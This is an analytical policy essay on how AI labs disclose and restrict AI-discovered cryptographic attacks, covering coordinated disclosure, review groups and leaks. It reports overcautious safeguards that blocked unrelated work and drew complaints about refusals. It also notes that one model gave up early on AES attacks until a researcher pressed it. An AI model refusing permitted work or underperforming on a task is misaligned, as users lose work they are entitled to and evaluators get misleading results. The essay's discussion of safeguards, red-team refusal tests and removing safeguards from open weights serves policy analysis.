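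A lab could require two people, one of them from outside the research team, to approve each new reader of a sensitive result. Secrecy may still not last, because rumours like those that preceded the December announcement, whatever their source, can encourage rivals to start looking for the same result. Tight restrictions can also exclude the people best able to check a result or design a replacement.

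### Review before publication

A reviewer deciding whether to publish needs the paper, the code, any formal proof and an assessment of what the result would weaken. The frameworks specify who approves a risk assessment or a model release, but not who approves a research paper. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on risk assessments and the plans that depend on them. Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, criticizes the company for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. This reliance is a particular problem for discoveries, because the company deciding whether to withhold a striking result would also gain prestige from publishing it.

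Labs could adapt the rules Anthropic follows for its own risk reports. The company must disclose each place where it removed text from the public version, and it aims to give a brief reason. If it removes a lot and the report covers a highly capable model, an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company must see the full version and comment publicly, including on the removals. With a similar rule for discoveries, the public would know that a lab was withholding something and whether an independent expert agreed with the decision. The rule would not work if merely revealing that a result existed would help attackers.

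In July Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found an attack with an immediate real-world impact, and said the answer would need input from academia, government and industry. After the December findings, the two companies had to decide how to handle weaknesses in systems people use, though they say the threat is not immediate. They have not published a general rule for handling such weaknesses.

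### What released models will help with

Once a lab releases a model, customers choose the problems it works on. The lab can screen their requests, the accounts behind them and the model's replies. Software does most of this screening, while people set the rules and review applications for wider access.

Anthropic offers the same model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 explains that anyone can use Claude Fable, which has safeguards to prevent certain tasks in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations can apply through a verification programme to use Claude Mythos for beneficial cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes Fable's original safeguards. One check looks for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity, and another uses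 a classifier, a program trained to recognize prohibited exchanges. The system blocks suspicious requests or passes them to a less capable model.

OpenAI trains Astra to refuse harmful requests, screens its use with classifiers and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. In tests that tried to get past these refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and account limits are meant to catch harmful requests that Astra does not refuse. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

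On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said they were increasing safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop "new attacks on widely used cryptography". They have not said exactly what the limits will be. Under a literal reading, a model could still explain a known attack or study a proposed scheme such as HAWK. Seven-round AES is harder to classify, because it is a shortened version of a widely used cipher but is not widely used itself.

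Broad limits also interfere with harmless work. Paddo's blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) reports that safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points, although the affected tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity. Fable 5.1 was already less restrictive than its predecessor. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that Anthropic eased the safeguards after customers complained about refusals, and that some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session.

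Safeguards hinder research on AI cryptanalysis more directly. Those that kept GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 out of CryptanalysisBench also kept outsiders from measuring the cryptanalytic ability that the safeguards were meant to control. OpenAI warns that its safeguards may also interrupt long-running agents, even on tasks that do not appear related to cybersecurity, which could include a long search for a mathematical proof.

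Defenders need the same abilities as attackers, because the main way to test a cipher is to try to break it. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* describes an open letter in which the two labs and more than 100 other companies said AI developers should give defenders their most capable models during major cyber incidents, but made no specific commitments. Access only during an incident would come too late for cryptography, because designers need to find weaknesses before anyone adopts a scheme.

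Labs rely mainly on verification programmes, which suit established organizations better than students or independent researchers, who have less of a record to check. A lab could therefore let everyone work without verification on heavily shortened ciphers and on schemes that are still in competitions. This would be a compromise, because some of the methods might carry over to systems in use.

None of these limits apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Google DeepMind acknowledges that releasing a model's weights may allow people to remove its safeguards. When assessing a release, the company considers whether a similar model with weaker protections is already public, because the release would then add less risk. If every lab reasoned this way, the least careful lab would set the standard for all of them. A better reason to limit closed models is that doing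 so delays attackers. If open-weight models reached the same ability a year later, organizations would have had a year to replace vulnerable algorithms.

### An illustration with four results

The table applies the same questions to three real results and a hypothetical one that lowers the security of a widely used encryption system from 128 bits to 100.

| Question | AlphaDev's sorting routine | Matrix multiplication exponent of 9/4 | Attack on HAWK | Invented weakness in deployed encryption |
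|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could it affect an encryption system? | No | Possibly, because some attacks multiply matrices | Yes | Yes |
| If correct, does it make the best attack cheaper at real sizes? | No | Not in any published case | Yes, from 2^150 to 2^108 for HAWK-512 | Yes, from 2^128 to 2^100 |
| Does anyone rely on the affected system? | No system affected | No system known to be affected | No | Yes, many people |
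| How long would a replacement take? | None needed | None needed | None needed, since the designers can withdraw it | Years |
| What should the lab do? | Publish | Publish and recheck security estimates | Tell the designers, then publish | Restrict access, check the result and warn those who can replace the system |

The sorting routine needs no further review after the first question, but for the 9/4 exponent, a cryptographer needs to review the estimates that depend on matrix multiplication. The answers would change if someone found a version of the method with small constant factors and a system's safety margin depended on Strassen's exponent.

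The attack on HAWK-512 removes 42 bits of security and the invented attack only 28, but the invented one needs much more caution. Publishing the HAWK attack helped prevent people from adopting a weakened scheme. The invented attack would take about 40,000 years at 10^18 operations a second, so it poses no immediate danger. But another 20-bit improvement would cut that to two weeks, and users would need years to replace the system.

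Often nobody will know at first whether a result makes an attack easier. A lab could withhold the result for a fixed period, such as a month, while a cryptographer examines it, and extend the delay only if someone gives a reason in writing. Without a deadline, a lab could end up keeping harmless mathematics secret indefinitely.

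## Whom to tell and what to publish

A laboratory that finds a weakness in an encryption system has to decide who should hear first, how long to wait before publishing and how much to reveal. For software bugs, security researchers mostly follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells those who can fix a weakness before telling the public. AI laboratories applied this practice to mathematics in 2026. It worked well for HAWK, the proposed signature scheme, which had a small team of designers and no users. It is much harder to apply to the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December, because people depend on the affected systems and nobody can replace them quickly.

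### How disclosure works for software bugs

A researcher who finds a bug sends the maker of the program a private report, usually with a short demonstration. The maker confirms the bug, fixes it and agrees with the researcher on a release date. On that date the maker releases the corrected version and tells users why they should install it. If many companies use the same faulty code, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all.

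Many finders also set a deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for bugs in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a bug. If the fix arrives in time, the team waits up to 30 more days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install it. The deadline prevents a company from leaving its customers exposed by never fixing the bug. Keeping the details secret long after a fix is released has little value, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed.

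Some bugs are in a design that many programs share. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to feed false answers to the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. The makers of the main domain name programs prepared fixes in secret and released them together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate about the details for a month, but one of them publicly guessed the method after 13 days. That expert knew only which system had the flaw, that it was serious and roughly what the fixes did.

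### Why mathematical flaws are harder to handle

Nobody owns RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography the way a company owns a program. NIST can withdraw a standard, but it cannot change the products that follow it. According to CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks*, a practical break might require software vendors, certificate authorities, network operators and standards bodies to act together. Warning all of them privately would mean telling thousands of people, which is close to publishing.

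The usual 90-day disclosure deadline doesn't fit either, because it would expire years before most organizations had replaced the algorithm. Even US civilian agencies have until 2035 to finish. But without a deadline, a lab or a government could keep the weakness secret indefinitely.

A mathematical attack can also be easier to reveal by accident, because it may depend on a single idea, while many software attacks depend on fine details of one program. Van Gent and Pulles had already published a proof that a certain symmetry in HAWK's lattice would weaken the scheme. If Anthropic had announced in June only that an attacker could find such a symmetry, specialists who knew the proof would have known what to look for. Even people who learn only that someone has found an attack have reason to think a search is worth their time.

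In one respect, the December weaknesses are easier to handle than a typical bug. A programmer needs to understand a bug to correct it, but an organization can replace an elliptic curve with ML-KEM without knowing how to attack the curve. The labs can therefore withhold their methods without preventing anyone from switching. This would not be true of a flaw in ML-KEM itself, because few organizations have another post-quantum method ready to use.

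### What earlier attempts at secrecy achieved

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the early 1970s. By 1974 its team knew about differential cryptanalysis, an attack that encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference and looks for patterns in how the results differ. The team made DES resistant to the attack but did not explain its design choices. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, described the reason for this silence in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). After discussions with the NSA, the team had decided that an explanation would reveal a technique that worked against many ciphers and would weaken the United States' lead in cryptography.

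Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered differential cryptanalysis and published it in 1990, so it stayed out of the open literature for about 16 years. DES users were protected from it throughout. But designers who didn't know of the technique kept building ciphers that were vulnerable to it, such as the Japanese cipher FEAL, published in 1987.

The United States also tried a voluntary review of academic papers. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, worried that open research on cryptography would damage national security, and the American Council on Education set up a group to consider the problem. In 1981 the group recommended that authors send their manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes, but authors could refuse. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he believed such restraints would harm research that civilians needed to protect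 their own data. Some authors took part for a while, but academic cryptographers now routinely publish without asking the agency.

The review was partly meant to protect the NSA's ability to read foreign communications. The agency has the same mixed interests today when a lab consults it about a weakness.

A third precedent is closer to ordinary software disclosure. In February 2017 Marc Stevens, Elie Bursztein and colleagues at Google and the Dutch research institute CWI announced *The first collision for full SHA-1*. SHA-1 is a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of a file, and a collision is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint. If one file is harmless and the other harmful, an attacker could get a signature on the harmless file and attach it to the harmful one. The team published its paper and two colliding PDF files but planned to wait 90 days before releasing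 the code.

Within days, others had written tools that produced new pairs of colliding PDFs without repeating the original computation of about 2^63 SHA-1 evaluations. If two files of this kind collide, adding the same ending to both gives another collision, so one published example was enough to make many more. The delay gave users of PDF signatures little protection. This did little harm because NIST had been telling people to stop using SHA-1 for signatures since 2011 and browser makers were already dropping it.

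In March 2026, Google researchers published evidence for an attack without revealing how to carry it out. They had designed a more efficient quantum circuit for breaking the elliptic-curve cryptography used in Bitcoin and estimated that it would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. They kept the circuit secret and released a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A program tested the hidden circuit on many inputs and checked its size, and the proof lets anyone verify that the program produced the reported result.

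A bug in the testing program could let a false claim pass, but the scheme still gives outsiders much more to examine than a company's word. Aaronson had early notice of the result, which reminded him of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needed and did not publish the answer.

Anthropic and OpenAI have not released anything similar for the December weaknesses. If an attack is fast enough to run, its discoverer can prove it works by solving a public challenge. For a slower attack, a lab could in principle give a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a Lean-checked argument that the attack has a stated running time. Either demonstration would reveal which system was affected, which the companies have also chosen to keep secret.

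### Five disclosures in 2026

| Discovery | Who heard before the public | Time before publication | What the lab withheld at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | HAWK's designers, US government and industry partners | Four to eight weeks for the designers | No part of the attack, as far as is known |
| Attack on seven-round AES | Academics, US government and industry partners | Not stated | No part of the attack, as far as is known |
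| OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Ryan Williams, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi | Not stated | No part of the proof, as far as is known |
| Quantum algorithm for structured lattices | Several members of an outside review group, and others | Two weeks for the review group | No part of the algorithm, as far as is known |
| December weaknesses | US government, which briefed Britain | Methods still unpublished | Algorithms affected, methods, attack costs and exact dates of discovery |

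HAWK was the easiest case. Anthropic sent the attack to the designers in June and notified NIST's public mailing list when it published on 28 July. This gave the designers time to check the attack and decide what to do, and everyone else following the competition got the details on the same day. Anthropic also delayed publishing the details of its attack on the cipher LEA, but only because the researchers were still working out how far it reached.

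许 reports that OpenAI asked Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead efforts to understand, check and release its proof refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo found the first version of the proof completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before the release. They also planned a working group to write a proof that people can fully read, an online review meeting by the end of 2026 and an in-person meeting in 2027.

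The three experts had no financial reason to approve the proof and were free to criticize it. But this arrangement suited a result that threatened no system in use. A lab with a practical attack would want a promise of confidentiality, and it could not reasonably expect experts to spend months on the work without pay.

Anthropic published the lattice papers later than it had planned. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written summary of an interview, reports what happened according to Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation. Around 20 lattice specialists had met at MIT, and Anthropic then distributed about 26 results. Drake said the company first planned to publish on Wednesday 25 November, moved the date to Friday because of Thanksgiving, and finally published on Monday. He also said that before publication Anthropic had lowered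 its estimate of the number of operations the attack needs from about 2^10,000 to about 2^1,000. If so, readers got a much better estimate because of the delay, although the attack would be wholly impractical at either figure.

Drake blamed that weekend's rumours on accidental leaks. He said that too many people had access and that they used Slack, a workplace chat service, instead of an encrypted messenger such as Signal. This is one participant's account, and Anthropic has not confirmed it. The rumours went far beyond anything in the papers. *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way* (Pearl, 2026) reproduces a post from 29 November about a supposed fast factoring method that would have let anyone impersonate the authorities that vouch for websites.

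Aaronson wrote that he did not understand why Anthropic had not released the paper as soon as the rumours started, since the attack was no immediate danger. The delay after that seems hard to justify, because users could not have done anything useful with three extra days of secrecy, and readers of the papers would have seen at once that the result was not about factoring.

In December, two separate discoveries caused difficulty because they became public within days of each other, one with full proofs and the other with almost no details. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, calls the process "messy and confusing" and describes how speculation grew increasingly dire in the absence of details. The companies and the government had consulted closely on what to disclose, yet the companies took three days after the NSA's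 warning to confirm that it had nothing to do with the lattice papers. They could have said so in the first announcement without helping an attacker.

### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

The outside reviewers of the lattice papers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers. CIRG reviews advances in cryptanalysis and advises on disclosing breaks, communicating with those affected and planning for resilience. Its members serve in a personal capacity and come mostly from universities in the United States, Europe and Asia. They include Dan Boneh (Stanford), Nadia Heninger (UC San Diego), Matthew Green (Johns Hopkins) and Williams, who led the review of OpenAI's proof. According to Basis Desk, Giacomo Fenzi and Alessandro Chiesa of the Swiss university EPFL started the initiative to connect AI labs, NIST and academic researchers.

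Most people learned about the group on 29 November from a link to its website posted by Steve Weis, a security researcher at Anthropic. In *'Not An Anthropic Group'*, Kanchwala cites a count of more than 1.9 million views by midday. Some readers took the post as a hint that Anthropic was about to announce a major break. Weis replied that CIRG "is an independent review group for cryptography work, not an Anthropic group" and that he had not meant to announce anything.

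Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, found that the group's website did not explain how the group chooses incidents, how it will publish its findings or whether it has any formal authority. The website also gives no information about funding or conflicts of interest.

None of the members lists an affiliation with Anthropic or OpenAI, which supports Weis's answer. But the group's independence also depends on what information it can get. Anthropic decided which lattice results to share, with whom and when, and CIRG cannot compel a company to show it anything. In their December statement, the two labs mentioned consulting the US government but did not mention CIRG.

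Some members also have a professional stake in what they review. Vadim Lyubashevsky co-led the design of two of the NIST standards that the group assessed in November. Vinod Vaikuntanathan lists an affiliation with Duality Technologies, the encryption company that Goldwasser co-founded. A panel without such ties would be hard to assemble, because the people who best understand lattice cryptography often built it. CIRG could publish its members' interests and ask anyone who designed a system not to draft the assessment of it.

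Its first statement asked AI labs for more openness and NIST for alternatives to structured lattices, so it was not simply favourable to Anthropic or to the designers of the standards. Drake said the organizers want to create a more formal successor, ideally an independent nonprofit. Such a body would be more useful if labs agreed in advance to show it any result that weakens a system in use.

### How a hashed title gave away a paper

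Outsiders knew the title of the main lattice paper hours before Anthropic published it. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, had posted a hash of the title. Aaronson explains that the hash would let Hoskinson prove later that he had known the title, without revealing it at the time. Michael DeBono then recovered the title with the help of two AI models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Fable.

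A good hash function is practically impossible to reverse, but anyone can test a guess by hashing the guessed title and comparing the result with the posted hash. A single wrong letter gives a completely different hash, so a match almost certainly means the guess is right. If a guesser is unsure about twelve words and has ten plausible choices for each, there are 10^12 possible titles. A computer that tests a billion a second can try them all in about 17 minutes.

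Language models help because they can predict how specialists phrase a title. DeBono's method had the same structure as an algorithm-discovery system. The models generated candidate titles, and the hash provided an exact test of each one.

Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random number to the title before hashing it, then publishing the title and the number later. If the number had 128 random bits, someone who knew every word of the title would still have about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities to test. Cryptographers have used this precaution for decades.

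How Hoskinson learned the title is unclear. Aaronson's post originally described him as one of many cryptographers Anthropic had briefed, but the later version that Tsai quotes omits this.

The leak probably helped the public more than it hurt. A specialist could tell from the title that the attack needed a quantum computer and applied to lattices, so it was not the rumoured method for factoring. But a title leaves out most of what determines whether an attack is practical. Aaronson revised his first assessment of structured lattices after seeing the paper. Partial disclosure can therefore mislead even a careful expert, although the information disclosed is accurate.

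A secret attack is harder to guess than a paper's title, because nobody has posted a hash of the December findings and checking a guess about the method would require developing the attack. Still, each published detail rules out some possibilities, and AI models make it easier to investigate the rest. A lab should therefore consider what outsiders could work out from all its statements together, including the titles of papers and the names of the experts it consults.

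### Publishing so that others can test

Cryptographers have usually favoured publication because a system earns trust by surviving attacks from people who did not design it. Goldwasser defends this tradition and does not believe that mathematical discoveries will stay within a few AI labs or one country. She objects to slowing the research itself, but considers responsible disclosure "essential" for discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to assess and repair the damage.

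In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in July, Green argued that this is an especially good time for public cryptanalysis because the world is in the middle of a historic change from RSA and elliptic curves to newer systems. A flaw does the least harm if it is found before everyone has adopted the replacement. That is a strong reason to publish attacks on proposed schemes and on the theory behind the new standards.

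The case for publication is weaker when an attack threatens a system that people cannot quickly replace. Secrecy is less valuable because others may rediscover the attack, but full publication immediately gives the method to every attacker, including those who would have taken years to find it. Publication also gives everyone the same information, but not everyone is equally able to respond. A large cloud company may be able to replace the system in months, while a hospital has to wait for the makers of its equipment.

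Publishing at an announced time would also reduce the opportunity to trade on secret information. Novaknown's *Anthropic Didn't Crack Encryption. The NSA's 'Immediately' Rests on a Secret* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.86% on 30 November amid rumours about encryption, before the papers came out. The papers described an impractical attack, so at least some buyers were probably betting on a different discovery, and anyone who had read the papers in advance would have known that those buyers were mistaken. Briefing more people, or waiting longer to publish, lets more people profit from such knowledge.

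### Withholding methods while users switch

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that the December weaknesses exist but not how the attacks work. This gives organizations a reason to replace old cryptography early without handing attackers a method.

The main difficulty with keeping a discovery secret is that others may soon find it too. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for 16 years when few people worked on the subject, but others have matched recent discoveries much sooner. The two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came out a day apart, and people outside Anthropic reached results similar to both of its July attacks within the same week. The two labs also found the December weaknesses separately. Some of this timing reflects researchers hurrying to publish once they see a rival's result, so it does not show how long a well-kept secret would last, but it does make a delay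 of many years look unrealistic.

Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that someone else finds a withheld attack. The chance that it is still secret after four years, at the end of 2030, is about 24%. By the end of 2035 it is 4%. Nobody knows the true rate, but unless it is very low, the attack will probably become known before the slowest organizations have switched. Withholding it would still protect those that switch in the first few years.

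Silence about the method also did not keep markets calm. Bitcoin fell about 27% in three days. Basis Desk showed it at about $59,300 on 2 December, the day of the NSA's warning, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) put it at about $43,300 on 5 December, before a brief rally to nearly $44,700. Prices move for many reasons, but Bitcoin's signatures depend on an elliptic curve, and the labs have not said whether the weaknesses affect it. Naming the affected algorithms might have reassured holders of bitcoin or alarmed them further. Until someone names them, anyone who knows whether Bitcoin is affected has an advantage over other traders.

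The labs have announced no date or condition for publishing their methods. A 90-day limit would be too short, but they could commit to reviewing the decision to withhold them every six months with an outside cryptographer. They could also promise to publish early if someone else does or if attackers start using the methods. Meanwhile, they could post a hash of the complete findings combined with a random number, so that they can later prove what they knew and when if people accuse them of waiting too long.

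### One government or several

Both labs are American, and both told the US government first. The NSA has the expertise to check an attack and the authority to change the rules for classified networks, so telling it early was an efficient way to protect important systems. Starting with the government also limited the number of people who knew about the attacks.

The NSA also breaks codes, however, so an unpatched weakness is valuable to it. The US government has a formal process, described in a 2017 charter, for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. In this case the government could not keep the weaknesses to itself, because two companies knew about them and were pressing for quick action. But the public cannot tell whether the government's advice on "what to disclose and when" served defenders, intelligence agencies or both.

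Other countries rely on the same cryptography. Britain learned of the discovery from the NSA, and Britain's confirmation gave the public a second official opinion. Governments without such close ties to the NSA may have had only the public advice. The Rupture Brief argues that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the "private holding" of two labs and the officials they consult.

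Telling more governments would make access fairer, but many national cyber agencies are linked to intelligence services. Britain's NCSC, for example, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. Any government that received the full method could use it to attack others, and each additional briefing would make a leak more likely. It might be better to share the method with very few people and give everyone the same practical warning at the same time. The warning would state which algorithms to replace first and by when, without explaining the attack.

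Such a warning would also help outsiders narrow their search for the weakness. This matters less if rediscovery is likely soon anyway, because without a warning, hostile governments with capable AI models will find the weakness while friendly ones still don't know what to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that other countries have research labs too, which is a reason to warn foreign defenders promptly as well as American ones.

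### Reporting failed attacks too

CIRG recommends that labs report failed attacks as well as successful ones, because the successes alone give a distorted picture. If a lab tests twenty ciphers and announces only that it has weakened two, readers don't learn that its attacks on the other eighteen failed, which may be the best available evidence that those ciphers are strong.

A useful report would have to state which model the lab used, how long it ran, which kinds of attack it tried and whether anyone checked that it had made a serious attempt. In its early runs on AES, Mythos Preview gave up before a researcher pressed it to continue. A report of those runs alone would have made seven-round AES look stronger than it was.

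Failed attacks are usually safe to publish, but a cryptographer should read them before publication, because they can save rivals wasted effort and a few contain promising ideas that someone else could complete. They are one of the few kinds of evidence that would help people who receive no private briefings. For example, a company choosing between two post-quantum schemes could compare how much effort each had withstood.

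Regular reports could reveal a discovery by what they omit. If a lab reported every three months that it had failed to weaken a widely used cipher and then left that cipher out, readers would guess that it had found something. Traders might react within minutes, and other labs would know where to look. A lab could reduce this risk by reporting once a year, with a delay, and by leaving out a few randomly chosen systems each time. It would have to admit that its reports are incomplete, but cryptographers would still learn far more from them than they know now.
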